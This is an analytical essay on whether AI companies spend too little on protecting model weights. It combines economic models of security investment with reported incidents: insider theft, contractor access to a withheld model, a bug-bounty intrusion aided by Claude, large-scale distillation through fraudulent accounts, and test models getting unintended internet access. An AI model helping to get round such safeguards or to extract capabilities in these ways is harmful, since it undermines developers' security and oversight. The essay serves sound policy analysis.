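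Coase (1974), in *The Lighthouse in Economics*, examined how British lighthouses had actually been built and paid for. Trinity House, a seamen's guild with public duties, built none between 1610 and 1675, while private individuals built at least ten. A patent from the Crown gave the builder the right to charge ships that benefited from the light. Agents, often customs officials, worked out which lighthouses a ship had passed and collected the tolls in port. Of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, private individuals had built 34 and still ran 22. A lighthouse could be very profitable. After Parliament transferred all of England's lighthouses to Trinity House in 1836, the owners of the Skerries light received £445,000 for it.

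Coase concluded that economists should stop using the lighthouse as an example of something only the government could provide, but he did not claim to have settled who should provide lighthouses.

His critics think he understated the government's role. Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, argues that the state did far more for private lighthouses than it does for an ordinary business, so "private" and "government" are too vague to describe the arrangement. Bertrand (2006), in *The Coasean analysis of lighthouse financing*, disputes that England had a relatively efficient private system. By contrast, Candela and Geloso (2018), in *The Lightship in Economics*, describe a private lightship, moored in the Thames estuary from 1731, that made a profit without the government enforcing payment. They blame Trinity House for crowding out other private lightships.

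The best data come from *Organizations and efficiency in public services* (2021), in which Bogart, Dunn and colleagues compared private lighthouses with Trinity House's around 1832. The private ones charged higher tolls and kept a larger share as profit, even after allowing for location and age. They take this as a sign of "some market failure", and add that the difference may have been smaller before 1820, when the government began pressing for lower tolls.

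Their article also weakens Coase's reply to Samuelson. Coase thought tolls deterred few ships if any, and by his figures they were less than 1% of the cost of running ships in British trade in 1971. But Bogart and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 to 7% of voyage costs for coal ships in the 18th century, and report that high tolls seem to have led ships to avoid small ports. So private lighthouses were possible, but they were expensive for their users.

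New technology later made some lighthouses harder to charge for. *An update concerning the economics of lighthouses* (Conversable Economist, 2020) summarises work by historian Theresa Levitt on the Fresnel lens, which from the 1820s made lights visible as far as the horizon. Older lights burned coal or candles, reached about five miles and mostly marked harbours, where a collector could charge every ship that came in. The new lights could guide ships past empty coasts, where charging was much harder. No private owner in England bought a Fresnel lens, while France's public lighthouse commission lit the country's entire coast with them. Private owners did accept some improvements, since Bogart and colleagues found that their lights were about as tall and as visible as Trinity House's in the early 1830s.

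Distillation may spread part of the benefit of paid access to people the supplier can't charge, as the lens did with the harbour light. The government could respond as the Crown did, by strengthening the supplier's right to payment and leaving the service in private hands, which would help a developer protect its income.

A toll like the one that funded lighthouses would do much less for protection against misuse. Lighthouse tolls worked because ships had to enter a port, where someone could collect the money. Nobody can collect a toll from the hospitals that escaped an attack because the theft of a model failed, and many of them are abroad. Coase noticed a similar difficulty with foreign ships that passed British lights without calling at British ports, and asked which government should make them pay. The companies that hold dangerous models are much easier to find than the people who benefit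 from their security. A government can therefore require those companies to take precautions, or pay for the precautions from taxes, without running the security itself.

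## Whether companies spend too little on security: free-rider and externality models

A rule that makes AI companies take security precautions is useful only if they would otherwise spend too little on them. Economists have built models that compare the amount a company would choose to spend with the amount that would be best for society.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). A company holds valuable information, and an attack on it will succeed with probability v unless the company improves its security. A successful attack costs the company L, so its expected loss is v × L.

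If the company spends an amount z on more security, the probability of a breach falls from v to S(z,v). Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, and that no amount of money reduces it to zero. The company wants the lowest possible sum of expected loss and security spending:

minimise S(z,v)L + z

It should keep spending while another dollar cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when the saving falls to exactly one dollar. If S′ is the change in the probability from one more dollar (a negative number), the company stops where

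−S′(z,v) × L = 1

The answer depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb solved the problem for two families of functions, in which a and b measure how effective the spending is:

S = v/(1 + az)ᵇ and S = v^(az + 1)

In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. For the first family with b = 1, the limit is 25%. A company that expects to lose $100 million should therefore spend at most $37 million on prevention, because protection beyond that costs more than it saves.

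In the second family, a company may do best to spend nothing on protecting information that is very easy to steal. With one set of Gordon and Loeb's figures, the company protects its information only if the probability of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. They give the example of a firm trying to sell part of its business, where so many people know about the plan that keeping it secret would be too expensive. An AI company might likewise make a sensible business decision to leave some of its know-how poorly guarded, even if a leak would harm other people.

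Suppose an AI company would lose $2 billion of business if someone stole its best model. A thief has a 50% chance of success, and further spending reduces that chance according to S = v/(1 + az), where a = 0.01 per $1 million. Solving the stopping condition gives

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

With v = 0.5 and L = 2,000 (in millions of dollars), avL is 10. The company spends (3.16 − 1)/0.01, or about $216 million, and the chance of theft falls to about 16%. Its expected loss falls from $1 billion to $316 million. Spending another $100 million on security would reduce the expected loss by only about $76 million.

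### Adding the harm to others

That company counts only its own losses. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, extends the model by including harm to others in L. The mathematics is otherwise unchanged, so the ceiling on spending becomes 37% of the total expected loss to the company and everyone else. Even very large external harm therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending.

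Suppose the theft would also cost other people $18 billion, for example because the thief uses the model to attack hospitals and banks. The total loss is then $20 billion and avL is 100, so the best amount to spend is (10 − 1)/0.01, or $900 million.

| | No further spending | What the company chooses | What is best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $0 | $216 million | $900 million |
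| Chance of theft | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Company's expected loss | $1,000 million | $316 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm to others | $9,000 million | $2,846 million | $900 million |
| Total cost | $10,000 million | $3,378 million | $1,900 million |

The company spends $684 million too little. The last dollar it spends saves it one dollar and saves other people nine dollars, because their losses are nine times as large. But it has no commercial reason to spend more. If it spent $900 million, its own total cost would be $1 billion, the same as if it had bought no extra security.

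The extra $684 million is about 8% of the $9 billion in expected harm to others, far below the 37% ceiling. A regulator could use the ceiling to reject an excessive demand, but not to set a budget.

Companies seem to overlook the costs that their security breaches impose on others. Gordon and colleagues interviewed senior executives involved in security spending and found that they gave little, if any, consideration to these externalities. They also studied major breaches at four companies, including the retailer Target and the bank JPMorgan Chase. The companies sharply increased their security spending immediately after the breaches. The breaches often hurt earnings that year but usually had no significant long-term effect on financial performance, such as the share price. None of the four was an AI developer, and a company whose main asset is a secret model might suffer more. Waiting for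 a breach before spending more would also be a worse policy for such a company, because the thief would keep a copy of the model.

### When protection depends on several companies

The Gordon-Loeb model has only one company, but AI companies' security often depends on one another. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian gives each company the payoff

P(F) × B − c × x

Here x is the company's own effort, c is the cost of each unit of effort, and B is what the company gains if the protection holds. P(F) is the chance that it holds, given the combined effort F. In Varian's three cases, F is the sum of the efforts (total effort), the smallest effort (weakest link), or the largest effort (best shot).

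Suppose two identical companies can buy security for $30 million per unit. The first unit of combined protection is worth $50 million to each company, and the second is worth another $20 million to each.

| Case | Example in AI | If each company decides alone | Best for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Sharing warnings about threats | One company buys one unit and gains $20 million; the other gains $50 million | Two units in all, for a joint gain of $80 million |
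| Weakest link | Several companies holding similar models | Both buy one unit and gain $20 million each, or neither buys any | One unit each, for a joint gain of $40 million |
| Best shot | Security research that everyone can use | One company buys one unit and gains $20 million; the other gains $50 million | One company buys two units, for a joint gain of $80 million |

Sharing threat warnings is close to the total-effort case, because each company's reports add to what the others know. Neither company buys the second unit, because it would cost the buyer $30 million and bring that company only $20 million, even though it would bring the two companies $40 million in total. When companies differ, Varian finds that the one with the most to gain relative to its costs supplies all the effort. As more companies join, the total effort that would be best for the group increases, but the amount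 they supply voluntarily stays the same. An exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum can avoid this shortfall if it shares warnings only with companies that contribute.

Companies with similar models are in the weakest-link case if a thief can find and attack the least secure of them. A company that buys protection alone pays $30 million and gets nothing, so each wants to match the other. A company that skimps also loses the protection, so free riding is not the problem. Identical companies can reach the best outcome voluntarily if they trust one another, and an agreed standard would help by showing them what level to match. Varian suggests that a legal standard of care could do this.

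Real companies differ, however, and the one that gains least from security relative to its costs sets the level of security for all of them. Varian finds that such a system becomes less reliable as more companies join, because a newcomer may find security especially expensive. A start-up that reached the frontier with a small security team could undo much of its larger rivals' work.

Security research is a best-shot problem when companies need only the best design. For example, once one company has developed and published a secure way for customers' programs to reach a model, a worse design adds nothing. The developer may stop too early because it ignores the benefit to other companies, or several companies may pay for the same work. Public funding can solve both problems, which supports CSET's proposal for the government to pay for such a design and publish it.

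In Varian's model, everyone who benefits from security can also contribute to it. Hospitals benefit from the security of an AI company's servers but can't contribute to it, so identical companies might all agree on a level of security that suits them and still leave outsiders badly protected.

### A race between two companies

A game between two companies illustrates Nevo's argument that competition puts the more careful company at a disadvantage. Suppose the companies share $4 billion of yearly profit equally when they release models at the same speed. Strong security costs a company $300 million a year and reduces its expected loss from theft from $600 million to $100 million, so it would be worth buying if it had no other effect. But it also delays new models, and a company slower than its rival loses $400 million of profit to that rival.

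| | Rival buys strong security | Rival moves fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company buys strong security** | $1.6 billion each | Company $1.2 billion, rival $1.8 billion |
| **Company moves fast** | Company $1.8 billion, rival $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion each |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns $200 million more by moving fast. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with $1.4 billion when they could have had $1.6 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A company that skimps on security here gains its rival's customers, whereas a free rider benefits from its rival's protection.

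The outcome depends on how much security slows a company down. Strong security saves each company $200 million before any effect on its market share. If losing market share by being slower cost each company less than that, both would buy strong security without a law. Competing companies should therefore be more willing to adopt guards and cameras at a data centre than isolated servers and strict limits on what researchers may read, which slow the work.

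A law with a penalty of more than $200 million for skimping on security would change both companies' choices and leave each $200 million better off. Each might therefore support the law if it also applied to its rival. Two companies that compete year after year could reach the same result without a law if each threatened to drop its own security when the other did. However, each would need to know what the other was doing, and companies keep most of their security measures secret.

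### Free-riding between countries

National laws can end a race between companies in the same country but not a race between countries. The philosopher Juvshik (2023) made this argument about AI regulation in general in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, soon after thousands of researchers and technology leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He argued that companies that kept training would get ahead while still sharing in the benefits of safer AI. Similarly, if the United States regulated AI research, China and Japan could continue their own programmes and benefit from American caution.

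Juvshik compares this to climate change. The Paris Agreement is voluntary and the United Nations cannot enforce it, so countries can go on polluting while others cut their emissions. He concludes that AI needs international cooperation under rules enforced by heavy fines or even the power to shut down experiments.

The same problem affects protection against theft. Suppose a quarter of the $18 billion of external harm in the worked example would fall on the company's home country. A government that counted only harm to its own residents, including the company's owners, would want the company to spend about $470 million on security.

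| Whose losses count | Total loss | Best spending | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $2 billion | $216 million | 16% |
| Its country's | $6.5 billion | $470 million | 9% |
| The world's | $20 billion | $900 million | 5% |

National regulation would therefore reduce the shortfall without removing it. Other countries could contribute to the remaining $430 million, but each would prefer the others to pay.

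A country that protects its military AI from a rival state gets much of the benefit itself, so this is worthwhile even without a treaty. Climate change is an imperfect parallel because a country gets only a small part of the benefit of cutting its emissions. Free riding is a greater danger when the thieves are criminals who could strike anywhere. Even then, if two countries have equally dangerous models and one guards them badly, the other has a selfish reason to help it improve its security, as in Varian's weakest-link case.

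### When more spending would not help

An external harm doesn't always mean that a company spends too little. The economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine made this point in their 1962 paper *Externality*. According to the economics blog Knowledge Problem, one of the paper's conclusions is that only some externalities are relevant to policy. An externality is relevant if taking it into account would change what people ought to do.

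Suppose the company could keep all criminals away from its model by spending $150 million on isolated servers. It would do so out of self-interest, to remove an expected loss of $1 billion. Other people would still have $18 billion at stake, but they would be no safer from those criminals if a government made the company spend more. The Gordon-Loeb model excludes this case because it assumes that extra spending always reduces the risk a little. That assumption seems reasonable for attacks by states, but less so for attacks by amateurs, whom a company may be able to keep out completely.

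Companies can also spend too much if their defences divert thieves to other companies, as Kobayashi's locks do. Suppose two companies each face a 20% chance of losing $2 billion. For $100 million, either can reduce its own chance by ten percentage points, but the other's chance rises by ten points. The first company buys the protection because it cuts its expected loss by $200 million. The second then does the same, so together they have spent $200 million and each still faces a 20% chance of loss.

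This seems to contradict the weakest-link case, in which companies may spend too little, but the two models differ in who is harmed. In Varian's model, a failure harms every company, while here a company that escapes theft loses nothing. A theft of dangerous weights would probably do both kinds of harm, since the victim would lose business and the public would be in danger whichever company was robbed. The public gains from better security only if thieves give up or can no longer find an easier target with an equally dangerous model.

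Attackers may also target a company's customers instead of the company. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper, models an attacker who can choose whether a financial firm or its clients bear the losses. When clients can't see how much the firm spends on security, the attacker targets the clients, because the firm has little reason to protect them.

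### Attackers who respond

In the Gordon-Loeb model the company's defences don't affect how hard anyone attacks. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who sees the defences and decides how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is

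1 − (1 − s)ʸ

The attacker keeps trying while another attempt is worth its cost. If a successful theft is worth G to the attacker and each attempt costs c, the attacker gives up altogether once

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

In Ebel and Mitra's model, as a company's security improves from a low level, the attacker makes more attempts, then fewer, and finally none. They call the spending needed to stop the attempts completely the "price of deterrence". They find that a company should generally spend substantially more than the Gordon-Loeb model recommends. Depending on the circumstances, it should spend enough to deter the attacker completely, spend a smaller amount, or add nothing, and a slight change in its vulnerability can sharply change the best amount.

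The worked example gives very different results for criminals and states. Suppose a stolen model is worth $100 million to a criminal group and $10 billion to a hostile state, and an attempt to steal it costs either of them $10 million.

| | Criminal group | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up if an attempt's chance of success is no more than | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Security spending needed to deter it | $425 million | About $50 billion |

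Against the criminals, the company would choose to spend the full $425 million, nearly twice the earlier $216 million. Deterring them costs less than the theft losses it prevents, so the company pays for it out of self-interest. Since the criminals then stay away, the external harm no longer justifies spending more.

Even spending $900 million on security, the amount that seemed best for everyone, does little to stop the state. Each attempt still has a 5% chance of success, so the state makes about 77 attempts, at a total cost of roughly $770 million, and has a 98% chance of getting the model. Deterring the state through security alone would cost more than the $20 billion of harm from the theft. A government might do better to make attacking more expensive, through arrests, sanctions or retaliation. The $900 million defence would be enough to deter the state if each attempt cost it about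 $513 million, including the expected cost of any punishment.

These figures exaggerate the state's advantage in one way, because the formula assumes that the company learns nothing from failed attempts. In practice, the third attempt might reveal the method and let the company block the next 74. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can spend money on finding flaws before an attack or repairing them quickly afterwards. It shows that quicker repair can shorten a breach without making it less likely. That would help a company whose model an intruder had altered, but it could not recover weights that a thief had already copied.

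### Unknown harms and uncertain returns

Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model for national or public assets, or for catastrophic losses. To prevent a loss that large, a company or government may reasonably spend more than the expected loss would justify, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Their analysis would therefore not cover the theft of an AI model that could help start a war.

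Even ordinary losses are difficult to estimate. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) estimated that attacks cost between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016, and concluded that externalities may lead private firms to spend too little on security. It counted stolen intellectual property and strategic information among the hardest losses to quantify, and these are what a thief would take from an AI company. The Council also studied how share prices reacted to news of 290 attacks and data breaches at 186 firms. This method measures what shareholders expect to lose, but not the harm to a firm's customers or to others outside the firm.

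In the worked example, the best level of spending rises roughly with the square root of the total loss, so an error in estimating the external harm leads to a proportionally smaller error in spending. If the external harm were $2 billion instead of $18 billion, the best spending would be about $347 million instead of $900 million. If it were $198 billion, the best spending would be about $3.1 billion. A hundredfold difference in harm therefore produces only a ninefold difference in spending. That range is still too wide for a regulator to set a precise budget, but the company's own choice of $216 million is too low in all three cases.

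That conclusion depends on the curve that links spending to the chance of a breach, and nobody knows its shape for an AI company. Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that some curves meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but justify spending up to half the expected loss, which is above their 37% ceiling. When he relaxed one technical condition slightly, the ceiling rose close to 100%. Mathematicians later proved that the 37% ceiling holds for a broad class of curves, as Ebel and Mitra note, but this doesn't show that real security follows one of them.

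The rule could also fail when security has high fixed costs. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can buy security in small amounts, each bringing some benefit. But a company that needs a new building to keep out the most capable states may get little for its money until the building is finished. It might have to choose between spending far more than 37% of its expected loss and accepting the risk.

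The best amount to spend on security also changes over time. Attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) model this in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* by assuming that each attack temporarily raises the likelihood of another. In their simulations, a budget that responds to attacks works considerably better than a fixed one. A company required to spend a set amount each year would lose this benefit.

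### What the models find about minimum standards

Ahnert and colleagues find that a minimum level of security can fully correct the underinvestment in their model. The regulator sets the minimum at the level firms would choose if clients could see how secure they were and pay accordingly. Making firms bear their clients' losses works equally well. Security ratings help less, because a firm has to pay to demonstrate its security and the attacker adjusts so that few firms find this worthwhile. Some attacks still succeed under all of these solutions, because preventing every attack would cost more than it saved.

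Their standard covers only losses that clients would pay to avoid, so a standard meant to protect the public would have to be higher.

In *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025) tested a mandatory minimum for security spending by simulating 5,000 companies and 50 ransomware groups, which lock up victims' data and demand money. In one version, each company chose the spending that gave it the highest expected return. In another, every company had to spend at least 2% of its resources on security, about twice the real-world average. The companies did better with the requirement, even though each had already made the best choice it could alone. Hastings and Sethumadhavan concluded that the main problem was poor coordination rather than bad decisions, and that security resembles a weakest-link game. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

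The simulation supports having a minimum for security spending, but the 2% figure would not transfer to frontier AI. Hastings and Sethumadhavan based the attackers on criminal groups that want ransoms, while a foreign state might want a model even if stealing it made no money. Ladish guessed that a company could stop such a state by spending about a third of its budget on security.

The closest of these models to the AI industry is about safety, not theft. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use the AI model in a chatbot and lose customers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice. Both the developer and the businesses can spend money to make such errors less likely. The relationship between spending and the likelihood of errors has the same form as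 one of Gordon and Loeb's functions.

The developer may invest too little in security because it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. The businesses would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so they don't arrange such a payment. The businesses themselves generally spend more on security than would maximise the industry's profits, because they compete with each other.

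Tsoy finds that minimum standards never reduce total investment in safety. A standard for the businesses has no effect if they already exceed it, and a stricter one makes the businesses or the developer spend more. If the regulator sets a standard for the developer instead, the businesses may cut their spending, but not by enough to cancel the gain. Other researchers had found, using an earlier model, that weak regulation could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition. Subsidies also increase investment without reducing profits, but they require public money.

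Standards can still be too strict. In Tsoy's model they reduce profits, so businesses may stop using the AI model, or the developer may leave the market. The AI company in the worked example might also leave if a regulator made it spend $900 million on security. Its combined cost of security and expected theft would rise from about $532 million to $1 billion, and it would stay in business only if its AI model earned more than that. A subsidy could cover any shortfall, and would be worth paying because other people's expected losses would fall by more than $1.9 billion.

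Tsoy's results also assume perfect enforcement and leave out catastrophic risks. The first assumption matters for security because an inspector can more easily check whether a company has bought a security system than whether that system would stop a spy. Gordon and colleagues warn that a badly aimed requirement can make a company less secure. If the company's security budget is fixed and already well spent, a rule that favours particular measures takes money from better ones.

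## How well AI companies are protected and what has been attacked

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the RAND level for protection against criminal groups and disloyal employees. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), the main finding is that neither company is sufficiently protected against sophisticated attacks by China and other states.

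### How far the safeguards reach

The newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the paper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic disputed the paper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

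That objection makes the rating less certain, but the rating could be either too low or too high. An outsider may miss defences that a company keeps secret or weaknesses that only its employees know about. The reported ratings also cover only two companies, and a thief could target a less secure company that nobody has publicly rated.

Anthropic's own publications broadly agree with the reviews. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company published a risk report in mid-August, which also disclosed a stronger model it had no plans to release. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, covers the report's pages on weight security. Anthropic designed its safeguards to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states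 that can attack through software flaws nobody else knows about. It says that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop such attackers.

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, defines these exclusions more precisely. The company excludes state programmes that specifically target it, about ten other groups with resources like a state's, and insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The last exclusion may help explain the reviewers' rating, because fully reaching RAND's third level (SL3) requires stopping an employee with access, which Anthropic does not claim to do.

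Anthropic widened this exclusion in May 2025. Its security standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working under a state's control, according to the company's history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. About a week later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

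Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it has achieved itself. According to the summary in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers keep the theft of weights from significantly raising the risk of catastrophe, even when malicious insiders have high levels of access. Anthropic presents this as an industry-wide goal, which is consistent with Nevo's point that a careful company falls behind if its rivals don't take the same care.

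The safeguards may still stop an attacker outside their scope. Anthropic lists ten controls on its model weights. These include requiring a second employee to approve access to the weights, allowing only approved software on staff computers, and limiting how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Such measures obstruct spies as well as criminals, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would be enough. It also withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version of the August report, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

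The companies have also tightened security at their offices. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company's most advanced AI group works. The companies are responding to real attempts to infiltrate them. The investigation describes a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs at the company under false identities.

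### Theft of weights

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of someone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The reporting of November and December 2026 covered how exposed the companies are and revealed no such theft.

Weights have also leaked after developers gave them to outsiders. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. These leaks reveal little about how well a company can guard a model that it keeps on its own servers, but they do show how quickly a leak becomes public when the person who takes the weights wants to share them.

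Other intruders have gained access to AI companies or their models, but none is reported to have taken weights. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which the company was withholding from general release because of its hacking abilities. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks before Anthropic found out. Anthropic then ended the access within 90 minutes, according to ai.rud.is, and found that the contractors had not reached any weights or customer data.

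In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) explains in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Such programmes invite outsiders to look for weaknesses so that the company can repair them. Breaking into a company is much easier than reaching its model weights, which it can keep behind further barriers. Even so, the three researchers had far fewer resources than the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop.

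### Theft of know-how

Theft of know-how has led to a conviction. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 and eventually took thousands of pages describing the company's AI chips, the systems that connect thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the software that runs them. While still employed at Google, he became involved with two technology companies in China, one of which he founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

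Ding already had permission to read much of what he took, so a stronger barrier against outsiders would not have stopped him. Google discovered the copying more than a year after it began, and only after he had appeared at an event in China as the head of his own company, so it might not have noticed a more discreet employee.

The case shows that theft of know-how happens, but it gives little idea of how often. Prosecutors need a suspect they can arrest, evidence they can show in court and a company willing to take part in a trial that may reveal more of its secrets. An engineer who explains a method to a new employer leaves much less evidence than one who copies thousands of pages. The case also doesn't show how much a rival gained, since a conviction for stealing secrets doesn't require proof that anyone used them to build a competing system.

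### Distillation

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's models, attributed distillation since February to seven Chinese developers, including Xiaomi and Zhipu, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic had named three in its earlier disclosure.

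Distillation is the best documented of these threats because the developer supplies every answer and can search its logs for suspicious patterns. It can see that a group of accounts collected millions of answers, but it can't tell from the logs what a company in China did with them or how good that company's model would have been without them.

People with knowledge of the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Dean Ball's doubts about its role in Kimi K3 carry some weight, because he works for OpenAI and so has no commercial reason to play it down.

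Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique, and did so in talks with the Americans in July, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but this defence does not address how the developers obtained the material. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic says that some of the developers got those answers through fraudulent accounts.

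Anthropic has tried to measure how much distillers gain. It counts an attack as successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to improve a model on tests of coding, hacking or biology. The 16 million exchanges in its earlier disclosure were about 1,600 times that number. The company now shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original, and paraphrases some of what the model writes between the steps of a task. To test these defences, it trained other models on transcripts of Claude's work. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

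As of mid-July, the defences applied to only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes off other ways of getting a model's abilities, so a company that makes distillation harder may also need to guard its weights more carefully.

### Attacks on data centres

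In early March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

Amazon divides each of its regions into separate zones that would not normally fail together, so a customer whose work is spread across them can keep going if one fails. The strikes in the Emirates put two of the three zones out of action, and this precaution was no longer enough. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

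These sites provided general cloud computing. The same attack on a centre for frontier AI would probably be harder to recover from, because a bank's website can move to spare computers in another country, whereas hardly anyone has a spare gigawatt of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $7 billion to $13 billion a year, so each idle day would waste about $19 million to $36 million, in addition to customers' losses.

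RAND's security levels cover only theft, not disruption, and some precautions against theft make disruption worse. Keeping a model's weights at a single guarded site leaves fewer places to steal them from, but it also means one strike can stop the service. Keeping copies at five sites lets the service continue if one is hit, but gives a thief five places to try.

The law also leaves air defence to the state, and one battery can protect both a data centre and the houses around it. The case for government responsibility is therefore much stronger for air defence than for locks and passwords. A company can protect itself by choosing safer locations and paying for spare capacity elsewhere.

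### What the lack of known thefts proves

The lack of any confirmed theft of frontier weights could mean that the companies' defences work, that few people have seriously tried, or that nobody noticed. It is more reassuring if a theft would be likely to become public.

Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. If nobody has heard of a theft, the probability that one has happened anyway is

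p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 30% chance of a theft.

| Chance that the public would have heard | Probability of a theft after hearing of none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

In the first case the clean record is strong evidence of safety, and in the last it changes almost nothing.

Whether the public learns that a model was stolen probably depends on the thief. Criminals want money, so they must eventually demand a ransom, find a buyer or use the model for crimes that investigators can study. An intelligence service gains most by staying silent. The victim may also keep quiet, as former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out in an essay about whether companies can protect their models. If the public never finds out, the theft may harm customers and national security while the company faces no consequences.

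The companies have also been slow to notice some of their own mistakes. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its usual checks for dangerous biology on the work of about 50,000 people who rate its models' answers, according to ai.rud.is. The same error had switched off the logging that would have revealed it. Thezvi writes that models Anthropic was testing had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that the company found out only through a review it began after similar trouble at OpenAI. These examples make it hard to assume that a frontier company would soon notice a skilled intruder. However, they were failures to supervise models and staff, and a company may watch its weights much more closely, since those controls exist to catch thieves.

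The absence of known thefts is therefore reasonable evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model, but only weak evidence that states have not. This is roughly what one would expect from companies at or just below SL3.

### Underinvestment or a sensible choice

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on security does not match their warnings about the dangers of AI. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to improve. Neither statement shows whether the companies spend too little, because low security could result from carelessness or from a careful calculation.

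*Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (Brundage, early 2025) argues that security burdens AI companies more by slowing their work than through spending on guards, hardware and software. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to a project, and if researchers can't discuss their work freely, fewer people are looking at each problem. When Brundage wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none would have accepted a measure that slowed research by half or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival. Companies therefore add security measures gradually, doing what they think they can without falling too far behind competitors.

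This is a plausible defence of the companies' choices, but only from the shareholders' point of view, because it leaves out the harm to others. The rating fits this defence well, since SL3 is about the level Ladish expected companies to reach under commercial incentives.

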